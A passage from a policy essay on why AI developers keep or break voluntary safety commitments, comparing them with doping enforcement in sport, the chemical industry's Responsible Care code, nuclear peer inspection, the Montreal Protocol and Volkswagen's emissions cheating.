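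The refusal also had a commercial benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. The dispute was public, so consumers could see what Anthropic had refused to do, whereas they can't see a company spend an extra month on testing. Within the same few weeks, Anthropic kept this expensive commitment but dropped another, its promise to pause.

### Leaders, laggards and timing

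Companies that trail the frontier are the most likely to leave a promise unfulfilled. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include most of the leading American developers, scored an average of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the eight that joined two months later (69 percent versus 45 percent). The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the difference reflects which companies chose to sign first more than the pledge's effect on their behavior.

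Accusations of breaking a specific rule, by contrast, mostly concern the leading developers, partly because they have more rules to break and partly because watchdogs pay more attention to the largest companies. Mistral never wrote a danger threshold and DeepSeek never signed a pledge, so they can't be accused of violations on those grounds. A count of accusations would therefore make OpenAI look worse than a developer that made no promises and published nothing.

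A company that leads overall can still be behind in one part of the market. Nolan notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex while trying to regain its lead in AI coding. This resembles the finding from laboratory experiments that players sometimes cut safety when they fall behind, though one product launch is very weak evidence for it.

The timing of the cases does little to support premise 2. GPT-5.3-Codex, the Deep Think upgrade and Anthropic's new policy all date from February 2026. OpenAI's pause, the joint calls for a slower pace and Anthropic's training delay all fall between late July and November. Developers seem to lapse or show restraint when their rivals do the same, which is how conditional cooperators behave. But a shared cause could produce the same clusters. A rush of competing releases would tempt every developer to lapse at once, and the summer's security incidents gave them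 all a reason to be careful.

The Pentagon dispute matches premise 2 most closely, because Anthropic's refusal created the opening for OpenAI's deal. Even here, OpenAI is not known to have broken any commitment by taking it.

Existing data cannot show whether a standard is least stable when nearly everyone complies, because nobody has observed AI developers at near-full compliance. The average score on the White House commitments was 53 percent, and two-fifths of the Seoul signatories missed their deadline by nine months or more. Only about half a dozen developers compete at the frontier, and a handful of dated cases among so few companies could form almost any pattern by chance. The evidence also comes mostly from the companies themselves, so it would not include any defection they successfully concealed. A proper test would need outside evaluators to measure every developer's compliance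 repeatedly, using the same method, through periods of both high and low compliance.

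## Doping in sport as evidence

Sport has come closer than the AI industry to measuring compliance repeatedly. Anti-doping bodies analyse hundreds of thousands of samples a year, and researchers have used other methods to estimate how many athletes dope. Athletes also face incentives similar to those of AI companies. Their rewards depend on rank, so a drug is worth taking only for the advantage it gives over rivals. Doping is a concealed defection that gives the largest advantage when everyone else is clean.

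Suppose eight equally good runners reach a final, and a drug makes a doped runner certain to beat any clean one. If no rival has doped, doping raises a runner's chance of winning from 12.5 percent to 100 percent. If one rival has doped, it raises the chance from zero to 50 percent, and if all seven have, it raises the chance from zero to 12.5 percent. This example is an extreme case of premise 2. With a weaker drug, which makes a doped runner twice as likely to win as each clean one, the gain is 9.7 percentage points if all seven rivals are clean and 5.8 if all seven have doped.

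### A favourite and an underdog

*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models two athletes who secretly and simultaneously decide whether to dope before a contest. The drawbacks of doping are the price of the drug, the risk to health and the athlete's dislike of cheating. If both dope, each has the same chance of winning as in a clean contest. A drug helps the underdog more, because the favourite already wins most of the time.

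Say the prize is worth 100 and doping costs 18. The favourite wins 70 percent of clean contests, 80 percent when only the favourite dopes and 40 percent when only the underdog does. Each athlete's gain from doping is then:

| | If the rival is clean | If the rival dopes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite | −8 | 12 |
| Underdog | 12 | −8 |

Premise 2 is true of the underdog and false of the favourite. The underdog gains from doping when the favourite is clean, but the favourite gains only when the underdog dopes. If both dope, the underdog's drug is a waste of money, so the underdog stops, and the favourite then has no reason to continue. In the only equilibrium, each chooses at random, with the favourite doping 60 percent of the time and the underdog 40 percent. Both do worse than in a drug-free contest, as the favourite's expected payoff falls from 70 to 58 and the underdog's from 30 to 24.

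The outcome depends on the cost of doping as a share of the prize. Both athletes dope if that share is smaller than the favourite's gain in winning probability from doping alone (0.1 here), and neither does if it is larger than the underdog's gain (0.3). Doubling the prize to 200 lowers the share from 0.18 to 0.09, so both dope. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each pays 18 for no advantage. Halving the prize to 50 raises the share to 0.36, so neither dopes. Berentsen suggests that rising prizes and salaries could explain the surge in doping cases in the late 1990s.

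Other models treat doping as a different game. Haugen (2004), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, finds that the equilibria are very often prisoner's dilemmas. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, adds a preference for fair play, which can turn Haugen's game into an assurance game. Athletes then prefer most that everyone stay clean, but doping is the safer choice for an athlete who is unsure what the others will do. *The multi-player performance-enhancing drug game* finds that, with more than two athletes, some ways of awarding prizes lead either everyone or no one to dope, while others have more complicated results.

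### Tests, bans and prizes

Now suppose that testers catch a doped athlete with some probability and never accuse a clean one. An underdog who dopes against a clean favourite gains 12 if nobody finds out, but being caught forfeits an expected prize of 60 and brings whatever penalty the rules add. The detection probability needed to keep the underdog clean is therefore 12 divided by the sum of 60 and the penalty. The same calculation for a prize of 200 gives the second column:

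| Punishment | Prize of 100 | Prize of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disqualification only | 20% | 35% |
| Disqualification and a ban that costs the athlete 180 | 5% | 14% |

Longer bans can make up for weak detection, but only up to a point if tests produce false positives. Suppose 5 percent of clean athletes wrongly test positive. In Berentsen's model, an honest athlete with a 2 percent chance of winning would rather not compete once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 times the prize. The sport would then fail the participation condition, because its rules would drive out honest athletes.

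Berentsen proposes punishing a doped winner more than a doped loser, since the loser has taken nothing from anyone. This can keep both athletes clean when equal penalties cannot, and it often needs fewer tests. O'Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion with penalties proportional to prizes.

Weak enforcement can be worse than none. Haugen points out that anti-doping work with little or no effect may leave athletes worse off, because they keep doping while bearing the burden of the controls. It can also give more athletes a reason to dope. In Berentsen's model, an underdog with no hope of beating the favourite has no reason to dope until testing begins, when the favourite might fail a test and the underdog could receive the prize.

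### How many athletes dope

In 2011 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the global rules on doping, invited researchers to develop a survey that athletes could answer honestly without risk. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues gave the survey to athletes at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, and published the results in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018).

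Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew, without saying who. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete said whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could know which question an athlete had answered, so a "yes" did not reveal that the athlete had doped.

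Researchers can still estimate how common doping is from the number of yes answers. Out of 900 athletes, about 300 would get the birthday question, and about half of those, or 150, would say yes. If 412 athletes said yes, about 262 of them came from the 600 who got the doping question, so the doping rate is about 44 percent.

The estimated prevalence of doping was 43.6 percent in Daegu and 57.1 percent in Doha, with margins of error of four to five percentage points. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives more cautious figures of at least 30 and 45 percent, which allow for various ways athletes might have answered incorrectly.

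A second method, used at the same events, gave much lower numbers. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used these counts to estimate that 21.2 percent had doped in Daegu and 10.6 percent in Doha. They argue that the 2018 figures don't fit other surveys of elite athletes, most of which find rates between 0 and 25 percent. They also warn that many people don't follow the instructions in such surveys, and estimate that 32 percent didn't in Daegu.

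Ulrich and colleagues reply that athletes had to keep the count in their heads and could easily lose track. The same method put dietary supplement use among athletes in Doha at only 8.6 percent, compared with 70 percent by the birthday method and about 70 percent in earlier research. Athletes have little reason to hide taking vitamins, so this result casts serious doubt on the lower doping estimates.

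Careless answers bias the birthday method too, by pushing its estimates towards 50 percent. But they could not have raised the Doha estimate above 50 percent. And if only 20 percent of the athletes in Daegu had doped, almost four-fifths of respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the estimate of 43.6 percent. The true rate there was probably well above 20 percent, though the precise 2018 figures deserve less confidence than their margins of error suggest.

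Blood samples can be used to estimate how common doping is without relying on athletes' honesty. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analysed 3,683 samples from the world championships of 2011 and 2013, where testers took blood from all participants. They combined seven blood measurements into a single score and simulated how the scores would be distributed if nobody doped, and if everybody took small doses of EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. They compared the real scores with these two simulated distributions and estimated that 18 percent of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15 percent in 2013.

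For the two events of 2011, the measures compare as follows. The test results come from the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works:

| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday survey, all doping in the past year | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting survey, all doping in the past year | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Blood scores, blood doping by endurance athletes | 18% | no estimate |

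The blood estimate leaves out steroids, stimulants and every other method, so the figure for doping as a whole could be higher. Even the lowest estimate for each event is about three times the rate of positive tests in Doha and 36 times the rate in Daegu.

### How many get caught

Worldwide, testing still catches few people. In 2023, 0.80 percent of 288,865 samples contained a banned substance or signs of a banned method, up from 0.77 percent the year before, according to WADA figures in Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, report that 0.6 to 0.7 percent of tested athletes are sanctioned each year. Pooling 34 studies that protect respondents with techniques such as the birthday method, they estimate that 14 percent of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples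 had doped in the past year, with a plausible range of 9 to 21 percent.

These figures suggest that a doped athlete has about a 5 percent chance of being punished in a given year. The estimate is rough, because the surveys and the tests cover different athletes and some sanctions are for accidental use. In the example of the favourite and the underdog, a 5 percent chance was just enough to deter the underdog from doping for a prize of 100, provided a ban meant a large loss, and far too little for a prize of 200.

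A country's rate of positive tests is a poor guide to how many of its athletes dope. Goemkarponn's *Doping woes India tops WADA 2024 positivity chart among major nations* summarises WADA's 2024 figures, which show rates of 3.6 percent for India, 1.1 for the United States, 0.7 for Russia and 0.2 for China. India may have more doping, or its testers may be better at choosing whom to test. Trends are just as ambiguous. Weightlifting's governing body, the IWF (2026), reports that positive findings fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. This decline could mean that fewer lifters are doping or that more are escaping detection.

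### Exploiting clean rivals or keeping up with doped ones

If athletes dope mainly to exploit clean rivals, as premise 2 implies, doping should become more tempting as a sport gets cleaner. If they instead dope because they think their rivals do, they resemble the conditional cooperators in laboratory games, and doping should become less tempting as the sport gets cleaner.

Professional cycling is the usual example of athletes doping to keep up with rivals. Oxera's *Unsportsmanlike conduct* (2018) describes how riders who believed that cheating was endemic could feel they had to dope to compete on equal terms. Athletes can also face pressure from their employers, since, according to the paper, teams may drop those who refuse to dope, leaving only those who give in.

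Studies of perceived prevalence find that people suspect more doping than they know of. In one study that Petróczi and colleagues describe, participants knew of doping by 3.9 percent of the people in their social networks but suspected it of 21.4 percent. Uvacsek and colleagues found in 2011 that Hungarian athletes who admitted to doping gave higher estimates of doping by others than those who did not admit to it.

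This correlation has at least three possible causes. Suspicion may lead athletes to dope. Dopers may assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, or exaggerate the problem to excuse themselves. Or a third factor may cause both, such as a team doctor who supplies the drugs and tells athletes that everyone uses them. An athlete on such a team would be right to give a high estimate. According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, promoters of the Enhanced Games, a commercial competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, have also cited an assumed high rate of secret doping as a reason to allow doping openly.

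Better evidence would come from a sport in which some athletes suddenly stopped doping and their rivals' response could be measured. Faiss and colleagues' data come close to this. Estimated blood doping among endurance athletes fell from 74 percent in 2011 to 9 percent in 2013 in one unnamed country, labelled N, and from 89 to 25 percent in another, labelled Q. The overall figures imply that doping among athletes from all other countries rose from about 12.5 to 15 percent.

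Premise 2 predicts a rise, but the observed rise is smaller than the margin of error, and leaving out the two countries with the largest falls was bound to make the rest look worse. At most, the data count against a strong version of the other explanation, in which a clean-up by the worst offenders quickly leads their rivals to stop doping.

Both motives probably operate at once, as they do in Berentsen's model. If AI developers behaved like his athletes, a company that had fallen behind would be tempted to exploit a careful leader, while the leader would cut its safety work mainly when it suspected that the others had cut theirs.

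### What changed enforcement

Testing at competitions misses a lot of doping. Steroids build muscle over months of training, and an athlete can stop taking them early enough to test clean on the day. Testers therefore began visiting athletes unannounced between events. World Aquatics took 4,073 of its 5,345 samples in 2025 out of competition. According to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, American athletes in the highest risk group must name an hour on every day of the year when testers can find them.

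The athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2009 and athletics in 2011, tracks an athlete's blood values over the years and flags changes that are hard to explain naturally. Because it relies on the effects of doping instead of traces of the drug, it helps detect the use of EPO, which the body also makes, and transfusions of an athlete's own blood, which no valid test detects directly. Faiss and colleagues expected the passport to reduce blood doping between 2011 and 2013, but the fall from 18 to 15 percent was too small to distinguish from chance. They measured only the passport's first two years in athletics, so it may have reduced doping more since then.

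Laboratories also freeze samples and test them again when methods improve. Since 2015 the World Anti-Doping Code has allowed ten years for bringing a case. An athlete who dopes now has to evade both today's tests and any developed over the next decade. Retests of samples from the 2012 London Olympics led to 73 violations and the loss of 31 medals.

Some of the largest doping cases began with witness accounts. Lance Armstrong went through hundreds of drug tests without a ban, and lost his seven Tour de France titles in 2012 after former teammates testified against him. Witnesses can also reveal who organised the doping, which a urine sample cannot. The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for more than 75 federations and event organisers, received 68 percent more reports through its confidential platform in 2024 than in 2023.

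Stripping medals is close to Berentsen's remedy because a champion loses more than an athlete who finished eighth. It works less well when it happens late. A cheat who loses a gold medal after eight years has already had eight years of sponsorship, and the athlete who receives the medal instead never stood on the podium as the winner.

### When athletes distrust the enforcer

All these methods assume that whoever runs the tests wants to catch cheats. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) add the sport's customers to the usual game-theoretic model of athletes and testers. If spectators and sponsors leave after a scandal, the organiser has a financial reason not to uncover one.

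Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from a government scheme to hide positive tests. When the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug, it told the sports ministry, which could order the laboratory to report a negative result. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, security officers secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles so that staff could replace the urine with clean urine collected months earlier. The tests detected the drugs, but officials used the results to protect the athletes who had taken them.

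Investigators learned of the scheme mainly from insiders. The first were Vitaly Stepanov, a former anti-doping official, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, followed later by the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov. The scandal also casts doubt on older data. The Moscow laboratory analysed Faiss and colleagues' 2013 blood samples, and its scores were systematically lower than those from 2011, for no apparent biological reason. The researchers corrected for the difference and report no sign of tampering, but their comparison depends on a laboratory that later lost its accreditation.

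The dispute over 23 Chinese swimmers shows that an enforcer can lose trust without proof that it did wrong. The swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national meet around New Year 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen and found no violation. WADA decided it had no basis for an appeal. Neither body told the public, and several swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD revealed the case in April 2024.

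The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA of a cover-up, which WADA denied. Eric Cottier, a Swiss former prosecutor, reviewed the case, found no favouritism and called the decision not to appeal reasonable. But WADA had chosen him as reviewer, and many American athletes and officials remained unconvinced. Distrust had begun to threaten the funding for enforcement, as the US government withheld its contributions. By November 2026 the US owed $11.4 million, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026), and WADA's own risk committee considered the agency's finances its biggest risk.

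Distrust of test results does the most damage if doping is an assurance game, in which athletes are willing to compete clean as long as they believe their rivals are clean too. After the Sochi scandal, a negative test from the Moscow laboratory no longer gave rivals a reason to believe that an athlete was clean. An AI auditor's reports would likewise fail to reassure competitors who did not trust them, however carefully the auditor worked.

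### Where the analogy fails

Thousands of athletes compete internationally, so one athlete can cheat without changing most rivals' prospects, and a federation can ban one without harming the sport. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and each is large enough for the others to watch and respond to, which makes retaliation easier than in sport. But suspending a developer would remove a sizeable part of the industry, and governments that rely on its models might object.

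The rules are also less settled in AI. WADA updates its list of banned substances every year and its Code every few years. A new version was about to take effect in December 2026, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026). But an athlete can always look up whether a drug is currently on the list. AI developers often write their own rules, change them within months and argue about what they mean. A better test would not have settled OpenAI's dispute over what its rules meant for the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex.

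Doping mostly harms the athletes who dope and the rivals they cheat, whereas an AI accident can injure people who never agreed to take part. A sport can survive with one competitor in seven breaking the rules, and arguably many sports have. But if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a compliance rate that WADA would consider a success could still be far too low for AI.

The final difference is that an enforcer can undo less in AI than in sport. An Olympic committee can give a medal to the runner-up, but no regulator can return the customers, staff and revenue that a developer won by skipping tests, or recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Late discovery is also less useful in AI. By the time a retest ten years later found a breach, the developer would have retired the model and built several others with the money it earned.

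## Industry codes and treaties that held or failed

Four cases from other industries have unusually good records of who followed a burdensome rule and who broke it: a chemical industry code, peer inspection of American nuclear plants, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a car-emissions law that Volkswagen evaded. Only the first two resemble AI developers' voluntary standards, because the treaty binds the states that ratify it and Volkswagen was bound by law. But the other two show how concealed defection escaped official checks and how outsiders eventually found it.

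### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and every chemical company's reputation suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

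The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided how and by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year. A member that neglected the code saved the cost of pollution controls and still benefited from the association's reputation. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

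Researchers could nevertheless measure what members did, because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their sectors, and then improved more slowly than non-members. This slower improvement is not statistically significant when the analysis allows for permanent differences between companies, but even then King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped.

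The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could cite progress. But its members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies join because they are having trouble cutting pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In a working-paper version, they give the example of Dow Chemical, which might be more likely to join if it faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plants of such companies pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, membership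 is the likely cause.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?", a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that a company does not apply what it learns at one plant to its others. It also varies with the data. The working paper, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to a plant's output, and only in some of its calculations. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

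King and Lenox suggest that a code could make pollution worse by letting clean and dirty companies display the same badge. Neighbours, investors and regulators then find it harder to tell them apart, so a dirty company that joins faces less pressure to improve.

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that joining made them less likely. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a steady release of toxic vapour does neither. A code without penalties may therefore work for risks that would harm its own members.

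In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would certify its members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the certification program, which began in 2005. Every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. But the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that it had reached any particular level of emissions.

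Certification made little measurable difference. The published version of the study by Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification was introduced and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results cannot rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect much from an auditor who checks only procedures.

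### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Another accident at any plant could have finished the whole industry, a position described in the title of Rees's standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*.

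A company could still save money by neglecting training and maintenance, or by running a reactor with known faults. But most electricity companies had regional monopolies at the time, so a careless company did not take customers from a careful one in another state. Premise 2, that a defector gains most when its rivals comply, therefore hardly applied. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, cite this lack of competition as one reason INPO did better than Responsible Care.

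The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its 2011 chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO's inspections worked. A team of about 20 visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

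INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 companies' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and it charged well-graded plants less. The insurer also required any company that left INPO to show that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, though no company had ever left.

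INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. INPO could also persuade companies by itself. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had dealt with safety problems.

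The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested these arrangements. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that Austin (1988), an executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC:

| Date | What happened at Peach Bottom |
| --- | --- |
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and warned the company's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5 |
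| October 1986 | INPO saw some improvement and gave it a 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC ordered a shutdown after reports that operators were sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO gave the plant a 5 again |

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter gives a less flattering account of INPO's role. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room staff more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. The company's own investigation later heard that almost every operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months, and that on one occasion everybody in the control room was asleep. INPO's inspectors had diagnosed the bad management years earlier, but they had also raised the plant's grade five months before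 the shutdown.

The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and proposed fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* notes that one reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December. Several executives lost their jobs after an industry panel convened by INPO condemned their recovery plan. INPO could not fine the company or close the plant itself, but Pate asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, who had power over the plant.

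American nuclear plants became much safer in the three decades after Three Mile Island. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The whole industry joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules in the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both bodies for lax inspections at some plants and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

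### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, to protect the ozone layer. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010, with a fund to help them pay for the change.

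A country that stayed out could have gone on making CFCs while others bore the cost of replacing them. The treaty's trade limits reduced that advantage. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell CFCs to them, and had to stop importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined therefore shrank the market open to those outside, so staying out became less attractive as membership grew, contrary to premise 2. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. The trade limits were not the only reason, because the fund and affordable substitutes also made joining easier.

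Trade limits between countries do little to stop a secret factory inside a member state. CFC-11 was a cheap and effective gas for making foam, so a manufacturer that kept using it could undercut competitors who paid for legal substitutes. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

Atmospheric measurements contradicted the official figures. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average before breaking down in the upper atmosphere, so its concentration would fall by about 2 percent a year if emissions stopped. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some, so the actual decline is slower, and scientists can estimate total emissions from the difference. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or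 a quarter, which leaks from old equipment could not plausibly explain.

Measurements from remote stations can show that somebody is emitting a gas, but locating the source requires stations nearby. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jumped when the wind had crossed certain areas. They used weather models to trace the air back to its source, and reported in 2019 that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions. The origin of the rest remained uncertain because much of the world has no station close enough to detect such a source.

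The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gathered further evidence on the ground, reporting in 2018 that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, some 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average.

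The fraud went on for about five years before scientists exposed it, and largely stopped within the next two years. Some of the damage is still to come, because foam made with illegal CFC-11 will leak for decades.

The illegal production of CFC-11 comes closer to premise 2 than anything AI developers are known to have done. It happened after nearly everyone had stopped production, when an illegal producer had few competitors left. But China had begun to restrict the main legal substitute, HCFC-141b, at about the time the illegal emissions rose, which would have made CFC-11 more tempting no matter how many other producers were complying.

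### Volkswagen's emissions software

American law limits nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in car exhaust. Diesel engines can meet the limit, but the necessary equipment makes the car more expensive to buy or run. In documents accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the American standard and attract enough customers. They instead used engine software to cheat on emissions tests.

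In the official test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory and ran through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, and switched on the full emission controls. On the road it turned them down, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

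Obeying the emissions rule put some of Volkswagen's rivals at a disadvantage. Mazda repeatedly postponed selling a diesel car in the United States because it could not get the performance it wanted within the limits. Meanwhile, Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" to customers who had few alternatives. This fits premise 2, since a cheat gains more when honest competitors stay out of the market, but it does not show that their absence caused the cheating.

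The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesels sold under the strict American rules to be clean on the road as well. It paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three cars with measuring equipment on board. In the engineers' 2014 report, a BMW mostly met the standard, but two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit.

For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesels' high emissions on the road and recalled cars for a repair that barely helped. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. The affair has cost it more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. The cheating in the United States began with 2009 models, so the threat of heavy penalties failed to deter it for about six years. Presumably those responsible did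 not expect anyone to measure exhaust on the road. The European Union has since added a road test.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Montreal Protocol | Volkswagen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility of a breach | Low under the code, though law required pollution reports | High to peers, but inspectors missed the sleeping operators | High for total emissions, patchy for their source | Low in the official test, high on the road |
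| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Weak among foam makers | Some, among German carmakers |
| Exclusion | Possible but never used | Threat to insurance | Loss of trade with members | Refusal of permission to sell |
| State backing | Little before certification | A regulator that could close plants | Governments that could raid factories | Regulators, courts and heavy fines |
| Result | No measured cut in pollution | Much safer plants, cause uncertain | CFCs nearly eliminated, one large fraud reversed | About six years of cheating, then heavy penalties |

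A shared reputation was not enough by itself to make members comply. Chemical companies and nuclear operators both knew that one disaster could discredit their whole industry, but only the nuclear operators built a system that put real pressure on the worst performers. Pollution data do not support the claim, repeated by the oil spill commission, that peer pressure made Responsible Care a success. King and Lenox point out that an industry worried about its image can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem.

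State backing did not guarantee honesty either. Volkswagen faced stronger legal powers than any chemical company did under Responsible Care, and cheated anyway because the official test was easy to recognise. In all three cases of deliberate concealment or neglect, the decisive evidence came from outside the routine checks: from visiting engineers at Peach Bottom, atmospheric scientists in the case of China's foam industry, and a university laboratory in Volkswagen's case. Insiders also provided the decisive evidence of Russian doping. The authorities were still necessary, because none of these people could have closed a plant or stopped a sale.

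King has since drawn a similar conclusion. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes his view that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups and on impartial compliance checks, often by third parties. Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, particularly since INPO had nearly all of them at once.

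### Codes that last because they ask for little

Responsible Care shows how hard it can be to tell whether a code has lasted because its members honour difficult commitments or because the commitments are easy to meet. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of the code's activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. By then, a company could do most of what the code required just by obeying the law, so high compliance would not have been evidence that the code had changed anyone's behaviour.

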